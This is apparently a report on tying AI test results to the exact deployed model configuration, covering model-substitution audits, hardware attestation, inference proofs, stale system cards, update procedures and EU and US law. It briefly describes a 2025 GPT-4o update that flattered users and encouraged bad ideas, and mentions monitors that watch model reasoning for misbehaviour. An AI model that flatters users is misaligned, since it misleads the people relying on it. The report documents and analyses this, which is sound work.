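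| Claimed model | Source of 10 percent of the answers | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
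| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25 percent substitution. A provider that forgets to update a service, or quietly goes back to an older version, may therefore be very hard to catch.

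On short answers, the rank test and an adapted equality test had no power to detect 10 percent substitution by the main substitutes. This comparison favors the new method, because Mei and colleagues required the older tests to allow for the same wide range of settings as the new one, which the older tests were not designed to do. But a tester who ignores this range will accuse honest providers. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 26.9 percent of the time in one setup.

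The label "honest" rests on the providers' documentation and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting, so one of the 26 could have been substituting answers undetected. Mei and colleagues also treated compressed copies as legitimate, so a pass does not show that the service runs the model at full precision.

An audit costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. One provider that adds its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. The helpdesk assistant has a long system prompt and a search tool, so it would probably also fail if the buyer compared it with the model alone. The buyer would need to compare it with a trusted copy of the whole configuration.

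### Closed models and reference outputs

The buyer cannot make a reference copy of the model if the developer keeps the weights secret. If a reseller sells the model, the buyer can use the developer's official API as the reference instead.

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used this approach to investigate "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a program that sends selected questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model.

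In a controlled trial, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11 failures. But some matches are odd for a provider trying to save money. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like the more expensive GPT-4o, so the closest match in a database may not be the model that is running.

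A matching fingerprint doesn't prove much either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly there, compared with 83.8 percent through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

The official API can't serve as a reference if the developer itself has changed the model, so Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the service's answers with its own earlier ones. On the day of the acceptance test, the broadband company could collect ten answers to each of 25 private prompts and repeat this every month. That would reveal many changes, but it would not show that the first batch came from the documented model. The company also needs a strict threshold for flagging a change, because with a false alarm rate of 5 percent per test, an unchanged service has a 46 percent chance of at least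 one false alarm in 12 monthly tests. At 1 percent, the chance is 11 percent.

Developers could make these comparisons much more useful by publishing reference outputs with each snapshot. A model card could link to a file with several hundred prompts, at least ten answers to each, and the exact settings. The file should cover every configuration the developer considers equivalent, because outsiders cannot generate those answers for a closed model. An outside evaluator could collect a second set during its own tests and publish only a hash of that file, keeping the prompts secret so that the provider couldn't give them special treatment.

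### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with a published one. Unlike an ordinary file signature, this signature covers what the machine has loaded.

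The hash must also cover the weights, or the provider could run the approved software with a different model. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey of the field, lists one product that includes the weights in the hash, Tinfoil's Modelwrap.

The protection slows a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by about 3 percent and made users wait 16 percent longer for the first token. With a single request, throughput fell by 15 percent. These figures come from a small model on one chip, so they may not hold for a large model spread over many chips.

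Attestation works for closed models because the chip can confirm the hash of the weights without revealing them. An evaluator could save the attested hash in the run record, and a buyer could later check that the live service reports the same one. But a router outside the protected area could send some requests elsewhere, so the buyer needs an attestation tied to the machine that answered.

The customer also has to trust the chip maker. Song objects that this means trusting the maker's keys and firmware, and that the method does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the vendor's security claims for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the provider being checked may have the machine in its own building.

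### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then sends an answer with a proof that those weights produced the answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues considered such proofs far too slow for large language models, citing a system that took 41 minutes for one prediction by a small image classifier. Since then researchers have made them much faster:

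| System | Model | Reported speed | Are the weights hidden? | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | No | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in batches | Yes | One token by default; optionally, a looser check of every token |
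| FlashProve-Next, November 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one proof | Yes | A random sample of the calculation |

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Song puts FlashProve's processing time at roughly 71 to 93 times that of an ordinary service. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. These figures depend heavily on the hardware and the method. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving just 16 tokens from versions of the old GPT-2 model on ordinary processors took 104 to 526 seconds.

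Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for an integer version of the model, which avoids the rounding differences between ordinary runs. A provider that uses Sable therefore has to serve the integer version. In Solberg's test, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions, so the scores in the provider's documents should also come from the integer version.

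Proofs could also support a test score. If the helpdesk ran on a model like Qwen2.5-32B and each test question needed at most 4,096 tokens, proving all 1,000 answers with Sable would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64. Anyone could then apply the scoring rule to the proved answers and check the total.

Sable is unsuitable for closed models because its proofs would leak the weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve hides the weights. Song's design goes further and publishes a single identifier, `model_id`, that commits the provider to the weights, number format, hidden system prompt and sampling rule. If evaluators included this identifier in their reports and obtained proofs for their test runs, buyers could check that the live service used the same configuration. The identifier could also replace much of the "not disclosed" row in the helpdesk manifest.

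Song checks random parts of the normal calculation instead of using an integer version, and allows for rounding. This method needs a large tolerance. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, affects far more than half of the calculation. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent means a proof needs about 6.6 times the resources.

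Buyers can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers rather than all of them. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for one request in ten, and the buyer asks for proofs of 50 randomly chosen past answers each month. The chance that all 50 came from the documented model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. At Sable's price, the 50 proofs would cost $3.20 if each request were no longer than 4,096 tokens. The provider would have to fix the random seeds in advance and serve a version of the model whose answers it can prove.

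## Keeping the links correct after updates

A proof or an attested hash covers only the configuration that ran at the time. The helpdesk supplier has changed its product twice since March, and the developer of the rented model can change the model without the supplier knowing. After any such change, a link may still open and its signature may still be valid, but readers can wrongly conclude that the linked results apply to the current configuration.

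### How links go stale

When the developer pointed "assist-latest" to a newer snapshot in June, any brochure that listed the 87 percent result under that name became wrong, although nobody had edited it.

A dated model name is reliable only as long as the provider keeps the snapshot. According to *AI Model Tracker*, an online log of API changes, OpenAI retired four old GPT-4 models on March 26, 2026, including the 2023 snapshot `gpt-4-0314`, and routed requests for them to GPT-4.1. Anyone who then repeated a 2023 test under that name would have got answers from a different model and might not have noticed. The same month, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Redirecting requests keeps customers' software running, but an error message would be better for reviewers because it would show that the original model is no longer available.

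Tests change as well. If the supplier fixes the scoring rule that accepted the false answer in row 412, every score from the old rule becomes doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a grading problem. The company had tested whether a monitor could detect misbehavior from the model's written reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did noticeably worse than GPT-5 on two groups of tests. People who read the samples found that much of the drop probably came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grading program. OpenAI decided to leave both groups out of future cards until it had fixed them. A reader who has only an older card would not know that the scores are in doubt.

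A web page can change without any change to the results it reports. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' documents, recorded a new hash for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card page in September 2026, but OpenAI had only changed some links to related articles. A reviewer can avoid most of these false alarms by hashing the PDF or the card's main text instead of the whole web page. Someone still has to check what changed before declaring a result out of date.

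When a provider withdraws a snapshot, the old result still holds for that snapshot, but outsiders can no longer repeat the test. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, according to *OpenAI models*, a page that tracks its releases. That gives the helpdesk supplier time to rerun its most important tests, collect reference outputs and mark the remaining results as no longer repeatable. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could repeat an old test, or let an auditor do so, after customers lose access. To test the whole product again, it would also need the old filters and serving software.

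### OpenAI's dated updates

OpenAI published three dated cards for the GPT-5.6 family: one on June 26, 2026 for a limited preview, one on July 9 for the full release, and one on August 6 for the new versions in ChatGPT. The August card did not replace the July one, so readers can still look up the July models, which remained in use in Codex.

The August document also gives separate scores for three versions of the previous ChatGPT model, all called GPT-5.5 Instant. The figures below, from OpenAI, are the shares of responses without disallowed content, so higher is better:

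| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

On all three tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant and worse than the June update. On gore, it scored 16 points higher than the original and 6 points lower than the update. If OpenAI had printed a single column headed "GPT-5.5 Instant", readers could have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was better or worse, depending on which version OpenAI had used.

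The same document has such a column for HealthBench, a test of health advice. According to a notice near the start, comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch, so the column should show the June version's scores. But in the safety tables, the same label without a month means the original version, so a reader cannot tell which version gave the health answers.

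The notice is reasonable, because a customer choosing between an old and a new model wants to know how the old one performs today. But the differences are not always slight, as two sets of HealthBench scores show. The first comes from the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, and the second from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. Neither includes the correction for answer length that OpenAI also reported in July.

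| Model | Score and average answer length, March | Score and average answer length, July |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3%, 2,676 characters | 60.7%, 2,645 characters |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6%, 3,311 characters | 55.7%, 2,275 characters |

GPT-5.4's HealthBench score fell 6.9 points in four months, and its answers became 31 percent shorter. OpenAI estimates that each additional 500 characters raises a score by 2.99 points, so the shorter answers could account for about 6.2 of the 6.9 points. Length does not explain GPT-5.2's drop of 2.6 points, because its answers stayed almost the same length. OpenAI gives no cause for either drop. It may have tested newer snapshots, used different settings or changed the grader.

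OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. But to make a valid comparison, readers would need the model snapshot and grader version next to each comparison score. The July card calls the older models' versions "recent snapshots" in its introduction and "latest versions" later, which may not mean the same thing.

Changing methods can also prevent OpenAI from checking its predictions. The GPT-5.5 card estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content in real use. By July OpenAI had real data to compare with the estimates, but it had changed the estimation method so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Running the old method once more alongside the new one would have preserved the link.

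OpenAI handled other changes to its tests well. In July, for example, it renamed its "violence" category "gore" and stated that the test was the same. Anyone who read that note could connect the old and new scores, though a program that searched for "violence" would miss the new ones.

### The change log for GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated change log, which had six entries within 26 days of publication. In the September 22 entry, OpenAI says it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A buyer who quoted the original scores can learn from this entry that they were wrong, but it doesn't include the old scores or the faulty setting, so the buyer needs a saved copy of the card to see how much the error changed the scores. In another entry, OpenAI says it removed a plot to reduce confusion. Anyone who cited that plot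 also needs a saved copy to check it.

On the same day, OpenAI reported that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It left the original results in the main text, added a note, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This is a good way to change a test, because readers can compare one model's scores on both versions and judge how much of a later difference in scores comes from the change to the test.

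The documents for the smaller GPT-6 models are harder to follow. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT Work and Codex. OpenAI described them in an appendix to Astra's card, then published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7 and an addendum for Luna on October 29. A reader who wants Luna's history must therefore find all three documents. GPT-6.1 Terra has no card of its own either, only OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

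OpenAI lists the updates and addenda as separate entries on its safety site, so the old documents remain available. The list does not show which entry replaces which, or which versions customers still use. A table with one row per version, listing its dates and documents, would provide this information.

OpenAI has become faster at publishing system cards and addenda. It changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, but didn't publish its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until October 27. For those 24 days, the newest document described a model that most users no longer got. In August 2026, OpenAI released new models and the document describing them on the same day.

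### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has less reason to revise old cards, because it now gives every updated model a new ID and usually a new card. Smaller releases may get an addendum, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in August 2025. In October 2024, by contrast, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the old name and described it in an addendum to the Claude 3 model card. The two models had different dates in their API IDs, but people who knew only the product name couldn't tell them apart.

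Google's Gemini model cards from 2025 included a "last updated" date and a notice that Google might add new evaluations as it revised the models. Readers can tell from the date that their copy is old, but they have to compare it with the newer version to find out which numbers changed.

Using Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods together would work better than using either alone. Readers could tell from Anthropic's IDs when the weights have changed and from OpenAI's change-log entries when the document has changed.

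### Documentation in public repositories

There is little evidence on how quickly model documentation goes out of date. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely revise their documents after major updates and that versioning is often improvised or missing. They examined the cards at one point in time, so this is their judgment, not a measurement. Chae and colleagues also looked at the contents of popular models' cards only once, in January 2026.

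For *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues examined 52,227 language models and found that 40.87 percent of changes to the weight files did not appear in the models' version names or documentation. They also found no significant difference between the kinds of changes in major and minor releases, so a reader can't assume that an update from 1.0 to 1.1 is small.

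That figure doesn't measure how many published scores became wrong. Some developers may only have converted the weights to another file format, which would leave the results valid. Because Hugging Face keeps the history of each repository, researchers could check whether developers updated the test results within, say, a month of each change to the weights. For closed models, they would have to rely on archived web pages and developers' disclosures about updates.

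### Two changes without a new model name

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI reported a week later that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. On April 27 it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

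ChatGPT users therefore got three different configurations under one name in less than a week. The GPT-4o system card dated from August 2024, so it could not have described any of these changes. If OpenAI had kept a public log with an entry for each change, users could have connected the flattery to the update at once, and testers could have set aside any results from those days. Nobody would have learned about the flattery from the log in advance, because OpenAI had not measured it. But an entry that mentioned the new training signal and listed the behaviors OpenAI had not tested might at least have prompted someone to test them.

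In September 2025, Anthropic described three overlapping faults that occurred without any change to the model weights. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A change on August 29 to how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16 percent during one hour on August 31. The other two faults began on August 25. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes caused the software to miss the most likely next token. Anthropic's own tests didn't catch the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

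A log of model versions would not have recorded any of this. A log of serving changes would have listed changes on August 25 and 29, so a customer whose scores fell that week could have asked about them. But the entries would have looked routine, since Anthropic did not know that it had introduced faults. The account it published afterwards is more useful for maintaining test records, because testers can use its dates to find the runs that need checking.

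Suppose someone tested Sonnet 4 on 1,000 separate questions during the worst hour. About 160 would have gone to the wrong servers. If those servers gave correct answers 10 percentage points less often, the total score would have dropped by only 1.6 points. The tester would probably have blamed chance, and a later reader could correct the mistake only if the run record included the date and the access route.

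### A procedure for updates

The helpdesk supplier can keep its records usable with four rules:

1. Never overwrite a record. Publish each new manifest, card, question set or report at its own address, and leave the old one in place with a notice that points to the new one. If a result was wrong, keep it and add the correction, the date and the reason.
2. Mark which components each result depends on. The manifest lists the components, but the supplier also has to note when a test bypassed one of them, and which questions and scoring rule it used.
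3. When a component changes, flag every result that depends on it. A program can find them by following the links backwards from the component. The flag belongs in the separate list of links, not in the run record.
4. Decide by a fixed date whether to rerun the test, argue that the result still applies, or withdraw it. Until then, nobody should quote it for the new configuration.

Withdrawing a result here means no longer claiming that it describes the current product. The count of 870 is still correct for the March configuration under the March scoring rule.

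The cheapest adequate response depends on what changed:

| Change | Results to flag | Response to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Alias moves to a new snapshot | All results quoted for the alias | Rerun on the new snapshot |
| New system prompt | Results measured with the prompt | Repeat a sample of questions |
| New output filter | Results measured through the filter | Run the new filter on saved answers |
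| Corrected answer key or scoring rule | All results that used it | Rescore the saved answers |
| Edited card | Results that rely on the edited passage | Compare the two texts |
| Snapshot withdrawn | All results from that snapshot | Mark them as no longer repeatable |

The procedure works only for changes that someone reports, so it misses changes to the undisclosed components in the helpdesk manifest. The supplier should therefore give each result an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, and check the service every month with private prompts.

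### What rechecking costs

Suppose a supplier has published 40 results, and each costs $600 to rerun. It measured 25 of them with an output filter, which checks every answer before the customer sees it, and the other 15 on the model alone. If the supplier has recorded which results depend on the filter, it has to rerun only those 25 when the filter changes, for $15,000. Without that record, it has to rerun all 40, for $24,000.

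The saving is worthwhile if the filter changes once or twice a year, but suppliers often adjust filters as they discover new problems. If the filter changed weekly, rerunning the 25 tests each time would cost 52 × $15,000, or $780,000 a year. Few suppliers of a helpdesk assistant would pay that, so a looser rule that they would follow is better.

The supplier can start by running the new filter on the answers it has already saved. If the new filter blocks and passes the same answers as the old one, the change gives no reason to expect different scores. If it treats 30 of 25,000 answers differently, a person can read all 30 in an hour or so. The check requires the answers as the model wrote them, before the old filter removed anything. It works poorly for agents, because a blocked step can change everything the agent does afterwards.

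Sampling is the next cheapest option. If the supplier repeats a tenth of the questions in each of the 25 tests, and costs fall in proportion, a weekly check costs $1,500, or $78,000 a year. Suppose a filter update wrongly blocks 20 of the 1,000 questions in one test. A random sample of 100 questions has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them, but only a 19 percent chance if the update blocks two questions. Because sampling often misses rare changes, a test in which a single failure matters, such as whether the assistant reveals another customer's address, needs a full rerun.

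The supplier can also set a materiality threshold, which is the smallest change that triggers a rerun. For example, it might rerun the tests only if the new and old filters give different results on more than 1 percent of the saved answers. As with the margin for equivalence, the supplier should agree on the threshold with the buyer beforehand.

Changes below such a threshold can add up. If each weekly update affects a different 0.5 percent of the answers, no single update triggers a rerun, yet after ten weeks the filter treats 5 percent of the answers differently. The supplier can prevent this by comparing each new filter with the last version it tested in full, instead of with the previous week's. The same updates would then trigger a rerun in the third week.

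An overall threshold can also miss a serious problem for a small group of customers. An update might block only three more questions in 1,000, but those three could be half of all the questions about closing the account of someone who has died. The supplier should check results by topic as well as in total.

A workable plan for the helpdesk might be to rerun all 25 tests in full every quarter and a 10 percent sample in each of the other 48 weeks. That would cost 4 × $15,000 + 48 × $1,500, or $132,000 a year, about a sixth of the cost of weekly full reruns. Releasing ordinary filter changes once a month would further reduce the number of checks, though urgent security fixes could not wait. Between full reruns, the supplier can print next to each score the date of the last full test, the filter version it used, and the number of updates since then.

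## Legal requirements and confidential evidence

No rule in the EU or California, and apparently none in New York, expressly requires a developer to state which configuration produced each test result and whether customers now get that configuration. Some rules require part of this information, but mostly in documents that only regulators see. NIST's draft AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

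The AI Act's most detailed documentation rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider's technical file must include "the version of the system reflecting its relation to previous versions", the versions of relevant software, and the changes the provider has made over the system's lifetime. It must also include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

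A provider that keeps all this has most of the material for a traceability link. However, Annex IV does not expressly require a test report to name the version tested. The file for a system changed in July could still contain a test report signed in March, and an inspector would have to work out from the dates that the test came before the change. The inspector could still object, because the European Commission's *Article 11* page states that the file must be up to date and must demonstrate that the system complies. The file is for national authorities and approved assessment bodies, and neither text requires the provider to publish its test reports.

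These duties will not apply until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators explained that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

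The helpdesk assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. Having a "safety function" is one way a system can become high-risk, but under the same regulation, software intended only for user assistance or service efficiency doesn't have one. The broadband company could still copy the wording on signed test reports into its contract and add that each report must name the configuration tested.

### General-purpose models

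Different rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page states that developers must "draw up and keep up-to-date" technical documentation that includes the results of the model's evaluation. They have to give it to regulators only "upon request". Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, which roughly means that it is among the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

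*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum that developers must document. Every developer must give the release date, architecture and number of parameters, but the annex has no entry for a version or snapshot. Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluation methods, metrics and results in detail, but the annex does not require them to link a result to a particular version.

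The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can fill some of the gap. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, request access to a model for its own tests, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission says it prefers technical talks with developers and regards these powers as a fallback.

### The Code of Practice

Many developers comply with these rules through a code of practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes as voluntary. Developers who don't sign it must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

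The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* covers ordinary documentation. Developers who sign the code must update this documentation when they release new versions of a model, and keep the earlier documents for ten years after the model goes on the market. A standard form has spaces for the document's version number, the date of the last update, and the names of all public versions of the model it covers.

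The form also has a "model authenticity" entry, where the developer can give a hash of the files for a downloadable model. For a hosted model, the suggested evidence is the web address of the service, which has the same weakness as an alias. The helpdesk supplier gets the version names but not this entry, which only regulators may ask for. The supplier can request further information that it needs to understand the model, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days, subject to trade secrets. For example, the supplier could ask which snapshot "assist-latest" pointed to on a given day.

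The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring a traceability link, though it applies only to models with systemic risk. Before release, the developer must write a Model Report that describes the versions on the market, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations", and gives the system prompt. The report must include all relevant test results, how the developer ran and scored each test, and how scores compare "across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings". A developer could hardly make that comparison without recording which version produced which score.

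The chapter's broad definition of "model" weakens this because it can cover many versions with different tools and safeguards. A developer could therefore report a result for "the model" without naming a snapshot, although the AI Office could ask for one.

The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In the helpdesk test, the assistant failed 130 of 1,000 questions, so five random samples would have about a 50 percent chance (0.87⁵) of including no failures. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

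The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The chapter gives these examples:

- A condition that the developer had listed in advance as undermining the justification has occurred.
- The model's abilities or behavior have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
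- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the tests do not predict behavior outside the test environment, or that better tests are available.

The developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing a deliberate change to the model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

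These triggers depend on systemic risk, so they would miss many changes that matter to a buyer. If the developer of the helpdesk's model adjusted a filter and the assistant answered 5 percent fewer billing questions correctly, the risk of a biological attack would not change, so the developer would not have to update the report.

The chapter also lets developers rely on an earlier assessment, much like the "result carried over from" link above. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant light benchmarks, and no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.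 This rule is sensible when one result depends on another, and the helpdesk supplier could use a similar deadline.

Finally, evaluations under the chapter must be reproducible, meaning others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this by letting an independent party repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. So a test can count as reproducible under the chapter even if only the developer and the AI Office can repeat it. The chapter separately requires "external validity", which a developer may show by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. This requirement comes close to a duty to discuss applicability.

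### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power, must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, report the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card can satisfy these requirements.

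SB 53 does not require developers to publish a snapshot, a test log or the settings of a run. A developer that changes a router, a filter or a system prompt may also decide that this is not a substantial modification of the model and publish nothing. SB 53 still helps outside readers because it makes a safety summary public, whereas the EU rules mostly give such information to regulators.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that bring it closer to California's law. The act will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services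 will have broad power to make rules. The department might be able to require version identifiers without a new law.

Both laws face some uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

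| Rule | What regulators can see | What must be public | Duty to tie each result to the deployed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Technical file with signed test reports | Not the test reports | Not express |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and test results, on request | Summary of the training content | None |
| Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Model Report, unredacted except where national security law requires | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Partial, through version descriptions and updates |
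| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Transparency report, with redactions | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosures and incident reports | Risk management documents | Apparently none |

The broadband company gets little direct help from any of this. It can read the public summaries, but it has no right to the developer's Model Report. For the test of the assistant itself, it has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

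### Linking to records that stay private

The helpdesk supplier may have good reasons not to publish its per-item file. The questions contain customers' own words, and the supplier wants to reuse those questions. It can still publish the link by showing the configuration, the date and the file's hash in the entry for run record 6f1d, while keeping the file private.

With tiered access, the public might see the score and the manifest, the buyer might read the answers under a confidentiality agreement, and an auditor might also see the developer's undisclosed filters. The auditor then publishes a short statement with the hash of each file it examined. An outside reader can check that these hashes match those in the supplier's links, but has to trust the auditor's judgment of the contents.

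A supplier can also publish a hash of a file and reveal the file later. On March 10, before the test, the helpdesk supplier publishes a hash of the questions and the scoring rule. After the run on March 16, it publishes a hash of the per-item file. In September an auditor receives both files and recomputes the hashes. If the first hash matches, the supplier did not change the questions or the rule after seeing the March results. If the second matches, nobody has edited the answers since the supplier published the hash, though the supplier could have invented them before then.

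Hashing alone may not keep the contents of a small file secret. If a file contains only the number of correct answers out of 1,000, there are 1,001 possibilities, and anyone could hash them all in under a second to find the score. The supplier can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it reveals the file.

The supplier can extend this to individual answers by hashing each of the 1,000 rows with a different random string and publishing the list of hashes. An auditor then picks 50 rows at random, and the supplier reveals only those. If the supplier had marked 50 wrong answers as correct, the sample would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one. The other 950 rows would stay private and usable for future tests.

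A published hash does not oblige anyone to produce the file, so the contract should state who may demand it and how long the supplier must keep it. As with signed runs, a dishonest supplier could publish several hashes and later reveal only the file with the best score, so suppliers should have to account for every hash they publish.

A supplier that can share nothing can still state what it has withheld, why, and who has seen it. SB 53 has a similar rule. It lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years.

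| Method | What an outside reader can verify | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Who reviewed the evidence, and that the hashes match | The reviewer's competence, independence and conclusions |
| Advance hash, file still private | That the supplier had committed to some file by that date | Everything about the contents |
| Advance hash, file later revealed | That the file is unchanged, and whether its contents support the score | That the run took place as recorded, and that the supplier hid no other runs |
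| Statement of what is withheld | Which parts of the evidence are missing from the public record | That the list is complete and the reasons are true |

### A proposal for NeurIPS

Reviewers for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, already ask authors for code and data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conference should apply stricter rules to papers that conclude an advanced model is safe enough. The paper describes an "evidential inversion" in which readers can often repeat ordinary benchmarks but can hardly ever repeat the tests used in deciding to release a model.

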